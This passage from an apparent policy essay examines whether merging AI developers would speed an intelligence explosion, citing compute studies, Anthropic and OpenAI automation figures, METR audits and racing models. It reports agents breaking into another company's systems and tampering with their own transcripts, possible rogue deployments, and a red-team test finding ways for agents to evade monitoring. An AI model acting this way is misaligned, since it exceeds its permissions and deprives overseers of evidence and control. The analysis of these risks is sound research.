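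They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Experiments may have to be large to be informative about a large model, so the number a firm can afford depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. Although each calculation got cheaper, each frontier experiment got more expensive. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

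To see how much depends on the answer, suppose that labour and compute start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies a firm's research labour by a thousand while its experiment compute stays the same. Whitfill and Wu's formula gives the following results, where 0.89 is a value they got by calculating the price of compute differently.

| σ | Research effort after a thousandfold increase in labour | Extra effect of five times as much experiment compute |
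|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much | 1.04 times |
| 0.89 | 16 times as much | 3 times |
| close to 0 | no change | 5 times |

With σ at 2.58, a firm would gain little from having its rivals' experiment compute. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, has over a third as much hardware as OpenAI and could probably run millions of AI researchers. Several firms could therefore start an explosion independently if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. A merged project would still have five times as many AI researchers, but any firm could reach that number as its own software improved. If software improves sixfold a year, a fivefold gain takes about eleven months, and at ten times that pace it takes less than five weeks.

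With σ close to zero, whoever has the most experiment compute moves fastest and stays ahead until someone else gets more. But the project would gain this advantage only if it used its extra chips for experiments. If it also made its training runs five times larger, each frontier experiment would need five times as much compute, and it could run no more of them than before.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a software-driven explosion can't happen when σ is below 1 unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. So pooling experiment compute is most valuable where software alone can't sustain an explosion. A merged project could still make much faster progress than any of its members, and its progress would keep accelerating if it also got new chips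 fast enough.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data cover 27 firm-years, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. The figure of 0.89 is also a bigger problem than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one falls on the other side of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could still be slightly above 1.

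Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on research compute. They had one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would matter little, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. The near-zero estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a firm can run, and they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and other research rather than final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the press report.

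AI companies could do a lot to settle this by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Until they do, other forecasts have the same gap. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, in which 49% of simulations produced an explosion, leaves out limits on experiment compute.

### How many researchers can work at once

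A merged project with all the researchers and experiments it could want would still have to divide the work among them. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do this in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Standard growth models leave out this limit. In them, each extra researcher helps less than the last, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

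Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and put the results together. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an example. At any moment, this technology limits how many researchers can be useful. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the standard prediction of an explosion is unchanged.
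- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology being improved, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, research speeds up without accelerating indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which of these applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model faster, to see when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

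The benefits of pooling chips are limited partly because many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A project with five times as many chips can run five times as many experiments at once but may not finish any of them sooner. AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large but one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

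These limits make pooling less valuable, especially late in the process. A firm that already has more AI researchers than it can coordinate gains little from adding a rival's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that as the number of AI researchers grows, they first divide up the tasks that are easiest to divide and are then left with harder ones. On that view, going from 10,000 researchers to 50,000 would help more than going from 10 million to 50 million.

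A merger could also reduce the variety of ideas. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with just Einstein and Niels Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. Five firms with five different models have some variety, which a merged project would lose if it used all its chips to run the best model. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

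### Merging five equal firms

Suppose five firms have the same staff, chips and software, and a government merges them. If research speed depends on inputs raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.5, the merged project is

$$5^{0.5} \approx 2.2$$

times as fast as any one of the firms was. Nobody has measured λ for a merger, so 0.5 is only an illustration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for research in general, which would give 3.3. Chan and colleagues' historical average of 1.40 would give 9.5, but an exponent above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed. Whitfill and Wu's model rules this out by assumption.

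The answer of 2.2 also assumes that the five firms learned nothing from one another before the merger. In reality, they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Let s be the share of each rival's work that a firm can already use and hasn't done itself. Each firm then has the benefit of 1 + 4s firms' work. If bureaucracy wastes a share b of the merged project's inputs, the gain in speed is

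$$\left(\frac{5(1-b)}{1+4s}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With no bureaucracy, this gives:

| Share of rivals' work already useful (s) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| A quarter | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Secrecy and duplication both keep s low. If all five firms run the same experiments, they learn nothing new from each other's published results, and the merger helps because one manager can assign five different experiments. If the firms already do different work and publish all of it, they are in effect one project and the merger adds nothing.

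People take ideas with them when they change jobs, but Trammell points out that AI systems that do research presumably won't leave to start a competitor. As these systems take over the work, fewer findings may leak between firms, so a merger would give each firm access to more findings that it didn't already have.

Waste in a merged project can cancel the gain from merging. If the firms already benefit from half of one another's work, merging them brings no speedup if bureaucracy wastes 40% of the merged project's inputs. If they already share everything, any waste makes the merged project slower than the separate firms. In that case, with λ at 0.5 and a fifth of the inputs wasted, it would be about 11% slower.

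Delays may do more damage than waste, because extra researchers can't make up for them. If each round of improvement takes thirteen weeks and approvals add two more, the merged project's advantage falls from 2.2 to about 1.9. If automation later cuts a round to two weeks and approvals still add two, the advantage falls to about 1.1.

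## AI companies that automate their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI are the nearest real examples of a large internal project, since no government has merged the leading AI companies. Both companies have published figures on how much research their AI does, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators examine data it normally keeps secret. These figures make it possible to check Goetz's claim that an explosion inside a giant organisation would come with more warning, "at least to someone".

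### What the companies measured

The 26% figure for August 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how the company does each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's contribution on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude worked at level 4 on 26% of the measured work and at level 5 on none of it. It at least collaborated on more than 90%.

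One obvious weakness is that Claude graded its own work. The figure also leaves out speed. Suppose it represents a share of researchers' working time, and that AI does its 26% instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research then goes only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx 1.35$$

times as fast. To double the pace, people would have to get through the other 74% about one and a half times as fast as well. That is plausible, since AI helps with most of it, but the 26% figure alone can't show whether it happened.

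OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) instead estimates how often agents succeed at research tasks. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

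OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives more detail about an earlier round of this analysis. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the tasks where success is hardest to define. Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate can rise without the agents improving if researchers learn what agents are good at, and it can stay flat while the agents improve if researchers choose more ambitious tasks. Agents also needed a lot of help with longer tasks. A person stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months.

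By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than people. But high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

METR tests models from different companies on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If that pace continued, they would reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, in roughly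 nine and a half months, although succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks.

The 27-hour figure covers tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that take more judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, and developers find it hard to train models on work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's trend also leaves out models that companies haven't released, which are the ones most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

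### Twice the pace at Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the AI itself is improving. METR tried to find out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

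The estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
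| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, in which case progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that it might soon.

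METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. This bears on the dispute about whether extra researchers help without extra experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate were right, additional AI labour would have achieved almost nothing by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from labour rules out the strongest versions of this view, but still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Davidson took the report as strong evidence that full automation would come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

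That argument depends on how much compute Anthropic's researchers had for experiments, which could have grown faster even if training compute didn't. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. Its researchers were running more experiments each in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown significantly.

Anthropic probably doubled its research pace with a small fraction of the world's chips. A speedup that large doesn't seem to require a national project, and several companies might achieve it at about the same time.

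### Who got the warning

Anthropic's experience is a small test of Goetz's claim about warning. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

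In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If progress were twice as fast as before, those sixteen weeks would bring as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace.

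In the same week, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) quotes the warning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, from the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI research as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold.

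Anthropic's staff therefore knew most, METR learned a good deal during its eleven weeks, and everyone else found out in November. Outsiders would have struggled to work it out themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed. The recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which made that argument much harder to sustain. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

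The public also has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. In this case, competition between firms reduced what outsiders could see. A single project without serious rivals would have less commercial reason to hide its methods, although a government running one might classify them.

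When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR considered the evidence inadequate but, based on what people had learned about the model since its release, agreed that the risk was very low. An outside reviewer can catch mistakes like this only if the company shares enough of its reasoning.

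Data centres are much easier to see than research. Cottier and Bye could estimate the size of Huawei's site from cooling equipment in satellite images, but such images don't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. In August, OpenAI tightened security for Astra, its most capable class of model. OpenAI's records show that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, leaving the total about the same. Someone watching only the data centre's electricity use would probably have noticed nothing, and would probably also miss a company moving chips from serving customers to automated research.

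Chan and colleagues found that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or don't specify which indicators the company must report. They cite frontier AI laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice, as well as Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026). They propose requiring standard figures on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and what goes wrong with internal systems. OpenAI also thinks governments should require companies to track and publish their progress towards self-improving AI.

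A distributed effort would have more people who might speak up, but it would be harder to inspect. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Doing the same at forty firms would take about twenty-one person-years. Inspectors would also have to choose which firms to visit, and they might skip a small one that had made a breakthrough.

Even a single inspection could take too long. If a firm were progressing at ten times the old pace, it would make what used to be more than two years' progress during an eleven-week assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing auditors or supervisors permanently inside some companies, and compare this to the work of the US nuclear regulator. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.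 Such arrangements seem practical for a handful of large projects.

### What AI researchers expected

Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that the best AI research systems would not be released to the public. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofit organisations. The team found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and looked for people who disagreed with one another.

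Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers worse. In 17 interviews, the researcher feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about secrecy, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a different count, with 17 of 25 researchers expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use.

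Twelve people mentioned competition as a reason for companies to keep research models in-house, because selling one would help rivals. Ten mentioned scarce compute. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so a company could gain more by using its model than by renting it out. But ten also thought companies would need to release their models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. One startup founder considered it expensive to hold a model back while rivals were selling theirs.

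These answers suggest that competition has two opposite effects on how much warning the public gets. Rivals give a company a reason to hide its research methods, but they also push it to sell products that outsiders can test. A single project with plenty of money and no close competitor would be under less pressure to sell products, so it might give the public less warning than several competing firms would, even if government inspectors could visit it more easily.

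Power concentration came up in six interviews. The researchers worried that the first company or country to automate AI research could then improve too fast for anyone else to catch up. Only one was particularly concerned about a winner-take-all outcome, in which the leader would gain permanent control over AI's future.

The sample doesn't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. One author developed the interview categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers about secrecy and risk. The interviews also took place before AI led a substantial part of any company's research. Still, the expectation about internal use has held up fairly well. METR needed special access to study the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report*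 (2026).

### Watching more agents than people can read

Knowing that a company is automating its research doesn't tell you what its agents are doing. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, which showed how badly oversight can fail even at a company with a large technical staff. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are part of the evidence investigators need to find out what happened.

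Part of the problem is scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated system checked actions before agents took them and blocked about one in 47,000, which implies more than 21,000 blocked actions that month. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. People examined only about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000. Human reviewers therefore see almost only what the automated systems flag, and are unlikely to see anything those systems miss.

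METR had warned of this kind of risk two months before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's defences by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the test began. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

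A distributed effort would have fewer agents in each place, so a single failure might involve fewer of them. But many small teams couldn't afford monitoring like Anthropic's or weeks of outside testing. The incident also doesn't show that small teams would be safer, because a medium-sized company could easily afford 1,200 agents.

### Stopping one programme

A large company can stop a dangerous activity across its whole operation with one decision. After OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its controls. A government seeking the same pause from forty firms would need every one of them to agree or obey.

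The pause was only partial. Most experiments with Astra-class models during those weeks tested the new safety and security measures, and some other work resumed under tighter restrictions. When OpenAI restricted Astra further in August, other models used most of the freed chips. OpenAI concluded that compute would move to other uses whenever a company introduced new controls. Even a well-enforced ban on one kind of training might therefore slow overall progress less than it appeared to, unless it also covered how the company used the spare chips.

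Company leaders also have the authority to decide against a pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down, while the company was describing how AI had sped up its research. Anthropic also called for a slowdown while its own progress accelerated. A single project that is easy to stop can still keep going because its managers don't want to lose their lead.

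### Auditors and employees

Outside auditors could make such decisions less dependent on managers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before it is clear what they should check. The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

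METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an audit depends on the auditor's terms. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it had the right to say when the company had removed information. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making its models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. An auditor hired by the firm it audits could face the same pressure, especially if the firm can choose a more accommodating one next time.

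Large companies can pay for safety teams that small groups couldn't afford, but they also control those employees' jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

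The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company needs to protect sensitive information, and some leaks could help competitors or attackers. But interviews with about fifteen employees were an important part of METR's assessment of Anthropic, and an auditor will learn less from such interviews if employees are unsure what they can safely say.

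## One Western AI project or several rivals

Employees who fall out with one frontier AI company can take their knowledge to another, and rival companies have the skill and the motive to expose one another's mistakes. Merging the United States' AI developers into one national project would remove those checks, along with the competition that makes companies hurry. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They consider a merger that leaves only one Western project training the most capable models from scratch, either because the others have joined it or because the government has closed them. They find it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, and tentatively guess that it would be bad.

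### How rivals push each other to cut corners

A developer with close competitors has a reason to spend less time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect merging AI projects to reduce this pressure within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race one another, and a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful. They may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

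Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about racing into a game in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team receives a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

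A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, so it comes to ε/n. The two balance when

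$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with both enmity and the number of teams.

How safe a team chooses to be depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams are more careful. If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and this isn't worth doing if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

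With e at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. With μ at 4 and all capabilities public, the risk for five teams is 45%, about twice the risk for two. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk for five teams drops to 27%, so halving enmity lowers the risk nearly as much as removing three teams. Swapping shares in one another's projects, as Hanson suggests developers do, would reduce enmity without a merger.

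In the model, five teams are safer than two only when capability matters a lot and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then skip precautions, and a weak team rarely beats four others. When enmity between teams (e) is 1, five teams become safer than two once the importance of capability (μ) exceeds about 7.3.

The model assumes that a team can make its AI perfectly safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. A single team has no rival to beat, so in the model it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. This result is too optimistic, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI perfectly safe. The formulas cover only the danger that racing adds, and a merged project would still face whatever danger remains for a careful developer.

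### When it helps to know a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If so, companies make AI development less safe when they publish figures like those Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026 about AI's share of their research.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that publicity can also make a race safer. In the earlier model, the team with the best score always wins. They add luck, so that with scores k₁ and k₂ the first of two teams wins with probability

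$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_1-k_2)\right)}.$$

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives the leading team a 62% chance of winning, and if m is 6, the chance is 95%. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a little safety improves a team's odds of winning by more.

When capabilities are public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, but rivals who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is stronger depends on m. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below 6.

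They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its production, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the US hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 the US, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

The leading AI companies seem closer to the case in which publicity is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar results on 3-SAT at about the same time, so neither seems far ahead, and if Ord is right that a short lead grows as progress accelerates, m could be high. This is a reason to give the most detailed measurements to inspectors and not to rivals, but a weak reason to tell the public nothing, since companies already learn a lot about one another from products, papers and new employees.

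In the simplest version of both models, only the winner's AI can do harm. But real companies run powerful agents long before anyone has won, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser's precautions count. A team's own caution then protects it less, because part of the risk depends on its rival's precautions. If both teams' precautions count equally, enmity is complete, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

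### China and the case against racing

Merging US projects would not end the rivalry with China. Pooling their compute might widen the US lead. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a larger lead would give the US less reason to hurry, which fits the formula in which the leader's safety is Δ/e. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to delay the US, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if the US government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause when a pause would help most.

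*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's interest, even if the country cares only about itself. The paper starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and then revises them. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| A country's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
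| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revisions | 3 | 1 |

Under the supporters' payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to a race between two countries because haste adds to several dangers, including loss of control over AI, misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. Racing also undermines safety research. Much of that research aims to find out when a system is too dangerous to build or use, and the answer helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next arrives.

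A country has less to gain from racing alone because being first may not be enough to dominate everyone else. It might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there.

The revised numbers still don't make holding back the safer bet. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing never does worse, unless a country's choice affects what its rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival races if the country races, and q the chance that it races if the country holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back pays only if

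$$q<\tfrac{2}{3}\,p.$$

On these illustrative numbers, restraint has to reduce the chance that the rival races by more than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. They also suggest agreements with inspections and sanctions, which would reduce q further. They note that a catastrophe such as human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the 1 in the table is too high and the case for restraint is stronger.

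### One bad AI or one good one

A reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note objected that extra projects are dangerous even if they don't race. The reader compared each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some good AIs and some misaligned ones, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with people's. More projects mean more draws, and so a greater chance of getting a misaligned AI. The reader thought that one misaligned AI could do more harm than a good one could prevent, because people are easy to kill and threaten. If so, a good AI that arrives three months before a bad one doesn't help much.

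If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic AI, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^n,$$

or 5% for one project, 23% for five and 87% for forty. These numbers probably exaggerate the difference. Companies use similar methods, so they are likely to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the risk would be 5% however many there were. A single project also draws more than once, since it trains a series of increasingly capable models. Five models from one company could be as dangerous as one model from each of five.

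In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a similar picture, which he compares to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. The reader who proposed the urn would partly agree, having argued that a careful project should inspect each AI and use the good ones to improve its methods before drawing again. The two would still disagree about whether several competing companies could be that patient.

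Davidson replied to the reader that one good project might save all the others. It could find and share a way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous, or show that a safer approach can make money. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that all five do is 1%. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success can protect everyone, and much worse if a single failure can ruin everyone. Davidson expected a single success to be enough for AI at the level of 2024 and for the next few years, but accepted that this could change once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

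The reader doubted that a company would share a valuable discovery with its rivals, and the record since then is mixed. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence out of the public report for fear of helping competitors. But that evidence was about capabilities, and a company might be more willing to share a method that only made AI safer.

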